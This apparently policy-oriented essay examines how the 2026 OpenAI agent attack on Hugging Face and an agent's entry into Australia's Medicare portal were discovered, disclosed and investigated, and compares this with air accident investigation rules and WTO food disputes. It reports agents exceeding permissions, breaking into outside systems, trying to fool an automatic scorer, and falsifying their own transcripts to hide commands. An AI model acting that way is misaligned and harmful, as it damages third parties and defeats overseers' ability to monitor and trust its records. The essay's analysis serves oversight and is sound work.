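Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. Staff used AI to reconstruct, from logs of more than 17,000 events, what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They tried commercial models first, but the providers' filters blocked the work because they cannot tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines.

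Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail from these logs, but could not identify who was behind it. It did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether the model was hosted or downloaded. It hired forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity on its internal network, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials (Willison,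 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then the attack had been over for six days and Hugging Face had disclosed it three days earlier. OpenAI's August technical report shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble much sooner.

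| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the ExploitGym test, and they let it continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders |
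| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 20 July | The two companies match their records | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after the second alert. According to its report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

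The public has this damaging evidence because OpenAI chose to publish it. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, helped validate the key findings. The outside researchers did not check this part of the account.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms of the invitation in detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, partly to fill gaps the investigators had pointed out in the data.

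The three researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI decided which dates and which seven questions the investigation covered. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's shorter post about the same work, lists what was out of scope:

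- how far the agents got into the systems they attacked
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how well OpenAI investigated itself and planned its repairs
- the agents' use of message boards in training since May, and their attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July

The researchers could not question the internal model that did most of the work, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

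METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission is to its credit, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had that worry.

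There was no common procedure for establishing the facts. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with AI companies or what their reports must include. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR has an interest in this idea because it would be an obvious candidate for the work, but the restrictions it listed are a good argument for independent investigation.

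### One count and two motives

Accounts of the attack generally report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Both figures come from METR and Redwood's count, which relied on data from OpenAI, so the accounts don't independently confirm each other. Hugging Face counted events rather than agents in its disclosure. METR adds that its data missed a small fraction of the activity, so the true numbers may be slightly higher.

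The accounts also agree on which models took part. OpenAI says an internal research model drove the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The agents' own records call for some caution, because more than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. Agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The researchers found only small trials of this trick and saw no sign that agents had altered the master copies. Still, the false entries give investigators a reason to compare a developer's logs with the victim's. This comparison can check only what the agents did on the victim's machines, since the victim has no record of their reasoning.

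The accounts differ on motive. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models were looking for solutions to the ExploitGym test and took them from Hugging Face's database. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's longer report at the end of July also described agents looking for answers. OpenAI had contributed to that report, so the two accounts were not independent.

METR and Redwood reached a different view after reading the agents' reasoning. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They expected the automatic scorer to reject such an answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI's test did not check how answers were obtained, and the agents could have cheated without leaving their own environment.

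The first account was partly right. Greenblatt reports that some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks and others for credentials or computing resources. OpenAI's August report still says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. METR had not seen that report before publication, so the two versions came out on the same day with different emphases, and nobody was responsible for deciding between them.

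METR's account has better evidence of motive because it cites what the agents wrote as they decided to join. Hugging Face could not have established motive alone, because its logs would look the same whether an agent copied a private test file for the answers or for clues about the scoring.

If the agents were only trying to get answers, a developer could reduce the risk by keeping the answers where the agents couldn't access them. Agents that try to deceive a scorer are a harder problem, because developers rely on automatic scorers to train and test models. However, Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

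Both August reports blame the agents' widespread cheating on tasks that were impossible or nearly so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. She also notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much the instructions contributed.

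OpenAI corrected its public account several times, adding dated updates to the original page. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure if the company makes them openly, because readers can then see what it knew and when. That seems right, but the corrections are also a reason not to settle on a motive in an official finding within the first week.

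Public authorities contributed little to the published record. Hugging Face told law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, and the European Commission later asked OpenAI about its incidents. But the three main accounts came from the victim, the company responsible and researchers it had invited.

### How Australia found out

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a portal where anyone can look up figures on health spending, a subject OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent accessed non-public parts of the portal. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC, so published accounts give both dates.

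Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the Medicare breach, and OpenAI found it only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
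|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
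| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell anyone in Australia, and its email took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body best placed to ask OpenAI technical questions, was among the last to hear.

Once it had the email, the government could check some of OpenAI's claims itself, but not others.

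| Question | Could Australia answer it alone? |
|---|---|
| Did the portal have a flaw? | Yes, once it knew where to look |
| Did the portal hold patient records? | Yes |
| What did the visitor read or change? | Partly, if the server kept good logs |
| Who was the visitor? | Probably not |
| What was the agent's task, and which safeguards did it have? | No |
| When did OpenAI find out? | No |
| Did its agents enter other Australian sites? | Only if every site searched its own logs |
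| Why did the email take nine days to reach the prime minister's office? | Yes |

Australia would probably never have asked most of these questions without the email. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it.

When Albanese announced the breach, he said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI's public account did not support this. But OpenAI's email of 10 September had told Services Australia that the agent created "a small test file" and read it back. The government had this statement while the public account left it out, so the dispute could have ended much sooner. "Files" may still overstate what happened, but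 the government and OpenAI did not really disagree about the main fact.

A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI had said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. This is probably the best-supported finding in the case, because the government knew what the portal contained and could check without OpenAI's records.

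### What only OpenAI could search

The number of Australian sites involved is much less certain. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent in the Medicare case accessed three government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports at least five federal and state websites for OpenAI's agents in general. Both figures could be right, and both depend on how far OpenAI has searched. Kwon told the hearing that the company had found no other Australian cases but would disclose any it found later.

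Few public bodies could repeat that search. OpenAI was using its own models and about 7,000 specialised chips to search around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, CAISI's 2026 funding of about $10 million would run out in 20 days. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025, so it would not reveal earlier intrusions. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company had looked and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Australia could not check that either, because its logs might show a suspicious visitor but not that the visitor was Claude.

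Kwon apologised at the hearing and said OpenAI had waited to contact anyone because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". OpenAI did not need all the facts to report the flaw in the portal, although a company that reports every oddity could overwhelm a small agency with false alarms. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in mid-September, by which time it had been open to anyone else who found it since June at the latest. Kwon accepted that a company should give notice even with partial information.

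Whether anyone broke the law is also unsettled. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. So no investigator or court had tested the claim that the agent acted legally.

### Who had to report what

No law required OpenAI to tell Australia. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, which does little good when it has not noticed the break-in.

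| Place | Duty on AI developers in summer 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | None | Government plans mandatory reporting, with a bill due in 2027 |
| United States, federal | Voluntary cooperation | Task force says developers must report security incidents |
| California | Report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days | Unchanged |
| European Union | Report serious incidents involving the most powerful models on the EU market | AI Office can enforce the duty since 2 August |

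California's duty comes from SB 53. Most of the incidents it defines as critical involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare incident is far from fitting this category, while the agents that tampered with their transcripts at OpenAI come fairly close, though a lawyer could argue either way.

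The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a severity scale. Signatories such as OpenAI must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. But these reports go to the AI Office, and the AI Act may not cover models that stay inside a company, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack and the one in the Medicare case. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so the Commission could argue that the Act covers the Hugging Face attack, but it can't make that argument for the Medicare case.

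A deadline could have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. About 55 of the 84 days before the email passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, and 29 passed afterwards. A 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward to 27 August, and a five-day limit to 17 August. Neither would have shortened the first 55 days, because the clock starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. A deadline alone may even reward a company for not looking hard. Regulators would need to combine it with a duty to monitor agents and search old records.

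On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the Australian government's review, including reporting within a fixed time. HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, that the length of the reporting period is unclear, and that new national standards will specify how companies should notify the government. Those standards matter because the September email sat unnoticed in a public inbox and then took another week to move up through the government.

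In the United States, the federal AI task force said on Friday 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) presents this as a sign that President Trump's opposition to binding requirements may be weakening. The article does not specify which incidents count, who receives the reports, how soon they are due, what happens to companies that fail to report, or whether foreign victims would be told. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach only to the US government, Australia would still have depended on that government to pass on the information. The registry that scientists proposed in October, which would eventually be made public, would have given Australia another chance to find out.

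### How serious were they?

People described the severity of both incidents very differently. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", while Hugging Face first described access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. Albanese called the Medicare breach a hack and later, according to HeadTopics, a minor one. Jo Briskey, the chair of the parliamentary inquiry, called it "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon said it was "not super-sophisticated".

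Most of these descriptions are compatible because the speakers were judging different things. OpenAI meant that the attack was new, Briskey was angry that OpenAI had kept quiet, and Kwon meant that the agent had not needed much skill. They had no shared scale that specified what to measure, and under any such scale, the ranking of the two incidents would have depended on its criteria.

| Criterion | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
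|---|---|---|
| Data taken | Private datasets, credentials and four private code repositories | Internal file names and non-public statistics |
| Control gained | Administrator-level access to a group of servers | Ability to run instructions on the portal's server |
| Time until the developer knew | About 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| Who detected it | The victim | The developer |
| Type of victim | Company that hosts other people's models and data | Government health agency |

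The Hugging Face incident was much worse than the Medicare incident in data taken and control gained, but the developer took longer to notice the Medicare incident. A scale for emergency responders would sensibly give most weight to data and control, since they determine how much there is to repair. A regulator that wants to know whether a company can control its agents should care more about how long the developer took to notice.

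An agreed scale would have narrowed the argument over words such as "unprecedented" and "minor", and a standard incident form would have dealt with the test file and the two dates in June. Neither would have resolved the dispute over motive, because investigators needed the agents' reasoning and, ideally, the model itself for that. A form also would not have shown whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests on 27 June. That would have required investigating the company's decisions, which were outside METR's remit.

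Australia's planned regulator would have power to evaluate models independently, but it would still need OpenAI to hand over an unreleased American model or its records. Information Age reports that Australia's main cybersecurity agencies want the government to let frontier companies train models in the country, partly to gain "access and influence". That might work, but both companies told the inquiry that training there would need changes to copyright law, and the government has refused them exemptions.

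The review also recommended that the government consider a new criminal offence. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, says the offence would apply when a company's model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would look for decisions like the one on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI disclosed that decision voluntarily, which a company expecting prosecution probably would not have done. Protecting companies that report promptly may help when they decide whether to send the email, but the protection would need to last through the investigation. Aviation has had to balance the same interests, helped by a rule that settles which state investigates a crash.

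## Air accident investigation: shared rules, one investigating state

When an airliner crashes abroad, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, gives the job of investigating to one state and gives several others the right to take part. The governments involved therefore do not have to negotiate over who investigates. ICAO's Council adopted the annex in 1951 and has revised it regularly since. Its rules cover how to investigate an accident and include no pass-or-fail test for aircraft. ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation, but it does not investigate crashes. According to an ICAO fact sheet, its officials join an investigation only if the state in charge asks for them.

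### How Annex 13 divides the work

| State | Role in the investigation |
|---|---|
| Where the accident happened (state of occurrence) | Runs the investigation, or delegates it by agreement, and controls the wreckage and recorders |
| Where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, and where its designer and manufacturer are based | Each may send a representative with full access to the evidence |
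| Any state that supplies facilities or experts on request | May send a representative, sometimes with a narrower role |
| Any state whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | May send an expert to visit the site and receive the facts released to the public |

If an aircraft crashes in international waters, the state of registry investigates. Manufacturers cannot take part independently, but their engineers can attend as advisers to their country's representative. Representatives may examine the wreckage and take part in reading the flight recorders and discussing the cause. In return, they must not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the investigating state's consent.

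The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Courts and regulators that assign blame must work separately from the investigators, who must normally keep cockpit voice recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings. A prosecutor who wants an airline's documents should get them from the airline, if it has them, not from the investigators.

Before publishing, the investigating state sends a draft report to the other participating states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigating state must then either change the report to reflect a comment or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comment. Appended comments must concern specific technical points. Under Annex 13, states do not vote on the cause and cannot appeal to ICAO, but the investigating state must reopen the case if significant new evidence appears.

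### EgyptAir 990: one set of recorders, two causes

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt was responsible for the investigation as the state of registry, but it delegated the work to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) by fax the same day.

NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) reconstructs the flight's last minutes from its recorders. The captain went to the toilet and left the relief first officer at the controls. The autopilot disconnected, the throttles moved to idle and, a second later, the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose) put the aircraft into a dive. The captain returned and asked, "What's happening?" The left elevator then moved to raise the nose while the right one moved to lower it, and the engines' fuel switches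 went to cutoff. The captain repeatedly said "Pull with me" before the recording stopped.

Investigators from both countries had the recorders' data, but they read much of the evidence differently.

| Evidence | NTSB | Egyptian investigators |
|---|---|---|
| An unclear phrase just after the captain left | Unintelligible, and the officer was alone | Some listeners heard "control it", and others may have been in the cockpit |
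| The officer quietly repeating "I rely on God" | Too calm for a pilot facing a sudden failure | An everyday request for help with a task |
| Elevators moving in opposite directions | The two pilots were working against each other | Consistent with a failure in the right elevator's actuators |
| Sheared rivets and a sheared pin from the right elevator's controls | No failure scenario matched the recorded flight | The best evidence of a mechanical defect |

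The NTSB concluded in March 2002 that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but it did not determine why he made them. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority maintained in its *Report of Investigation of Accident* that he did not dive the aircraft deliberately. The two bodies disagreed about whether his control inputs or a mechanical fault started the dive, but they did not strictly contradict each other on intent, because the NTSB had reached no conclusion about it.

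The NTSB has the better case. The throttles moved to idle before the steep nose-down movement, which is hard to explain as a reaction to a failed elevator. The NTSB also examined four failure scenarios in depth and found that the pilots could have recovered from each. Egypt also suggested that the officer was dodging an unknown object, which would explain why a pilot might dive on purpose. The NTSB found no conflicting traffic, but Egypt complained that the United States had refused to release radar data needed to test the idea. Annex 13 entitles representatives to all relevant evidence, but states can still disagree about what is relevant.

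Egypt also complained that the NTSB often ignored Egyptian investigators' input and that they learned of the NTSB's views from the press. Egypt had given up control of the investigation, including the final wording of the report, in the first hours. The NTSB attached Egypt's response to its report, Egypt published a separate report, and neither government had to change its conclusions. The aviation journalist David Learmount compared the two reports and found that they agreed only on the aircraft's flight path.

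### Ethiopian 302: comments left out

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia ran the investigation, and the United States took part as the country of design and manufacture. France took part because Ethiopia had asked the French investigation bureau, the BEA, for help. The BEA extracted the data from the flight recorders.

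All three countries' investigators agreed that the aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, had pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a sensor. They disagreed about why the sensor had failed and how much the crew's actions mattered. Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults that had existed since the aircraft was built. The NTSB thought that a foreign object, probably a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

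Ethiopia published its final report on 23 December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash, although Annex 13 aims for 12 months. AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022) reports that Ethiopia had omitted American comments, most of them about human factors. On 27 December the NTSB published the comments itself and noted that the report had changed significantly since the last draft it had seen. On 3 January the BEA published its own criticisms in *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023). It also thought the report had paid too little attention to the crew. On 24 January the NTSB (2023) objected to several other findings. One of these, according to AVweb's *NTSB Announces Detailed Criticism Of Ethiopia's Max 8 Accident Findings* (2023), was that electrical problems had caused the false readings.

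Both main parties had a national company to protect, Boeing for the United States and the state-owned airline for Ethiopia. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, so it had little reason to shift blame away from Boeing. France's agreement with the NTSB about the crew is therefore stronger evidence than the NTSB's opinion alone.

The Ethiopian report and the foreign comments were both published, but the dispute between them was not resolved. Most of the repair work had gone ahead in the meantime. Annex 13 lets investigators recommend safety measures at any stage, and the NTSB had sent seven recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration in September 2019. Regulators began letting the aircraft fly again in late 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS. The cause of the sensor failure still matters because a factory wiring fault, unlike a bird strike, could be present in other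 aircraft.

### Malaysia Airlines 17: from cause to responsibility

Malaysia Airlines flight 17 broke up over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing all 298 people on board. Ukraine delegated the safety investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. Separate proceedings addressed who was to blame.

| Body | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
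| Dutch Safety Board, October 2015 | What brought the aircraft down? | A Buk surface-to-air missile |
| Dutch-led criminal investigation, September 2016 | Where did the missile come from? | A launch site in separatist-held territory, using a launcher brought from Russia |
| Dutch court, November 2022 | Who was criminally responsible? | Two Russians and a Ukrainian, convicted of murder in their absence |
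| ICAO Council, May 2025 | Did Russia break the Chicago Convention? | Yes |

Russia took part in the safety investigation, and the dispute over the technical findings was quite narrow. Almaz-Antey, the Russian company that makes Buk missiles, accepted that a Buk had hit the aircraft but argued that it was an older type, fired from a different place. The dispute over responsibility was much wider. Russia denied any involvement, called the Dutch verdict "scandalous" and said it would not extradite its citizens, according to InDaily Queensland's *UN aviation body rules Russia downed MH17* (2025).

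In 2022, Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the ICAO Council over the downing of Flight MH17, using the Convention's procedure for disputes between states, which is separate from Annex 13. Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014* (2025) reports that Russia stopped taking part in the case in the summer of 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", in ICAO's words, and that Russia had breached the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* (2025) describes this as the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between members.

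The Council ruled on a contested finding almost 11 years after the crash. Its members are governments, so its vote can be criticised as political, like the IAEA Board's vote on Iran. The ruling also didn't settle the matter, because Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, and under the Convention such an appeal suspends the decision until the court rules.

### What the rules achieved

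Because the countries had access to the same recorders, their technical disputes stayed specific. Egypt and the United States argued about a sheared pin, a few unclear syllables and some radar returns, while Ethiopia and the United States argued about one sensor. An engineer in a third country can read both sides' arguments and form a view. Foreign governments were much less able to assess Washington's decision to cut off access to Fable 5, because they had neither the model nor the evidence against it.

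The right to append a dissent also makes it harder for an investigating state to present a disputed cause as agreed. But Ethiopia could leave the NTSB's and BEA's comments out of its report without ICAO stepping in, and the two agencies could only publish them elsewhere. This worked because both are well known and their press releases attract attention. A small country with a good technical objection might get much less notice.

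Annex 13 couldn't make Egypt, Ethiopia or Russia accept a finding, and its drafters did not try to. A government can reject the official cause of a crash and still fix the fault, which is probably why states tolerate foreign investigators. This arrangement is harder to maintain when the finding amounts to an accusation, as it did for the relief first officer of EgyptAir 990.

### Proposals for AI

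Several researchers have suggested borrowing from this system. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a US National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. The board would review plans for important systems, monitor them in use and investigate failures. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a recorder that would store what a robot sensed and the internal state behind its decisions. METR has similarly called for independent investigation of the worst AI incidents.

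The NTSB already investigates some AI failures on the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found from the car's data that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber took part and supplied data, much as an aircraft manufacturer would. Everything relevant, including the car, the company and the victim, was in the United States.

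These precedents mostly concern how one country can learn from a failure. Annex 13 is more distinctive in settling which country investigates and what the others may see. The Medicare breach is a reasonable test of whether that would work for AI. Australia, as the state of occurrence, would run the investigation. The United States, where OpenAI is based, could send a representative with OpenAI's engineers as advisers.

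Annex 13 would also have improved the way Australia found out, but only if OpenAI had already told the US government, because the duty to notify falls on governments. If the state of occurrence is unaware of a serious incident, the state of registry or of the operator must notify that state. Notification must not wait for complete information, so OpenAI's stated wish to understand more of the facts would not have justified a delay.

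### Who keeps the recorder?

ICAO standards require airliners to carry recorders, and after a crash these usually lie in the wreckage, under the control of the investigating state. No such rule covers AI agents, so the developer decides what to log and how long to keep it, and stores the logs on its own servers. If Australia had asked under an AI version of Annex 13, the United States would have had to share the relevant information "available to it", but OpenAI's logs might not have been available to the US government. An AI version would need national laws that let the developer's home state obtain the logs and require it to share them.

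The recorder would also have to be one that agents cannot alter, since some agents in the Hugging Face case put false entries in their transcripts. A developer could copy each action, as it happens, to a separate system that agents cannot change. An outside body could hold digital fingerprints of the log files, so that investigators could tell whether anyone had changed them later. The fingerprints would not reveal information that the developer had designed the log to omit from the start.

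AI investigators can have much more evidence about why an agent acted than air accident investigators have about a pilot. The recorders on EgyptAir 990 captured control movements and a few words, and the NTSB could not establish why the officer acted as he did. METR and Redwood could read what the agents wrote while deciding to attack, although written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced an agent. Investigators with a preserved model could also repeat the incident hundreds of times under the same conditions and count how often it happened, which is impossible with a pilot's decision.

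### No single place, no fixed version

The Medicare portal belonged to one government, so choosing the investigating state would be easy. Hugging Face has users around the world, and an attack on it can involve servers in several countries. If an online model gave thousands of people in 40 countries the same dangerous medical advice, each of those countries could claim to be the state of occurrence.

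From 26 November 2026, Annex 13 covers certain remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilots may be in another country. The place of occurrence is still where the accident happens, but investigators may also examine the remote pilot station and its data link. For AI, this suggests giving the case to the country where the harm occurred, with a right to evidence from the developer's country. When harm is spread widely, the affected countries could agree to delegate the investigation to one of them, as Ukraine delegated the Flight 17 investigation to the Netherlands. A rule that assigns the investigator automatically would be safer, because countries that disagree about the cause may also disagree about who should investigate.

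The remaining difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. Investigators can go back to wreckage, and thousands of aircraft of the same type may fly for decades, so a recommendation about one can protect passengers on the rest. METR and Redwood, by contrast, could not question the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A rule for AI would have to require developers to preserve the exact version involved, with its instructions, tools and settings, and give investigators a working copy. Even then, a report that took Annex 13's 12 months would often be out of date, like the UN panel's yearly reports. Recommendations would do more good if they covered what carries over from one model to the next, such as how the company scores its tests and who has the authority to stop them after an alert.

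## Food safety disputes at the World Trade Organization

Under the air accident rules, no higher body reviews the investigators' findings, so Egypt and Ethiopia could keep their own explanations. Governments gave the World Trade Organization (WTO) more power over food disputes. Since 1995 it has ruled on import bans that one country defends as protecting health and another regards as protecting farmers. It has therefore had to decide how far to re-examine a national finding of risk, a question known as the standard of review.

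The WTO's rules on food safety and on animal and plant health are in the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), an annex to the agreement that established the WTO. For food, the SPS Agreement refers governments to the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of standards that member states adopt in a commission run by two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Independent scientists, often on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), assess a substance before governments decide on the limit.

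### What a government may do

| Choice | What the SPS Agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Conform to the Codex standard (Article 3.2) | Nothing more. The measure is presumed lawful, though a complainant can rebut this |
| Use parts of the Codex standard (Article 3.1) | The usual rules on evidence, without the presumption |
| Set a stricter level of protection (Article 3.3) | A risk assessment that reasonably supports the measure (Article 5.1) |
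| Act provisionally when evidence is insufficient (Article 5.7) | A basis in the available information, a search for more, and a review within a reasonable time |

Each country chooses how much risk to accept. As Norway argued in the first big case, one country may want almost no deaths from a substance while another accepts one per million people a year. The WTO can examine only whether the evidence supports the measure a country has adopted to reach its chosen level of risk.

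In a WTO dispute over a food safety measure, the complaining country must first present enough evidence of a violation, whether or not the measure follows Codex. An early WTO panel had held that a country departing from Codex had to prove its case, but the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, reversed this in 1998. It thought the panel's rule could penalise governments for choosing more protection, and it refused to turn Codex recommendations into binding law.

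Article 4 of the SPS Agreement requires an importing country to accept another country's different food safety measures if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The exporter must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing. Britain had no comparable right of access when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the model to AISI.

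### Voting on a safe dose

The presumption gave countries a reason to contest Codex standards. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, Codex members considered limits for five growth hormones used in beef cattle in the United States and Canada but banned in the EU. In its report on the meeting, the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1995) welcomed the new role of its standards as recognition of its work. Its members then split almost evenly over the limits for two of the hormones.

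| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995: postpone the limits for beef hormones | 28 | 31 | 5 | Failed |
| 1995: adopt those limits | 33 | 29 | 7 | Adopted |
| 1995: postpone limits for bovine somatotropin | 33 | 31 | 6 | Postponed |
| 2012: adopt limits for ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | Adopted |

The vote that adopted the hormone limits would have been tied if two delegations had changed sides. Members voted in secret at the request of the United States. An observer from the European Commission protested that secrecy contradicted Codex's promise of more transparency and cast doubt on the value of its standards. Several EU governments dissociated themselves from parts of his statement.

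Countries at the same meeting also voted on whether to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. Seven countries switched sides between the two votes, including Britain, which wanted to delay the limits for beef hormones but not those for somatotropin. Codex postponed the somatotropin limits and still had not adopted them in 2015, even with a third expert assessment, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

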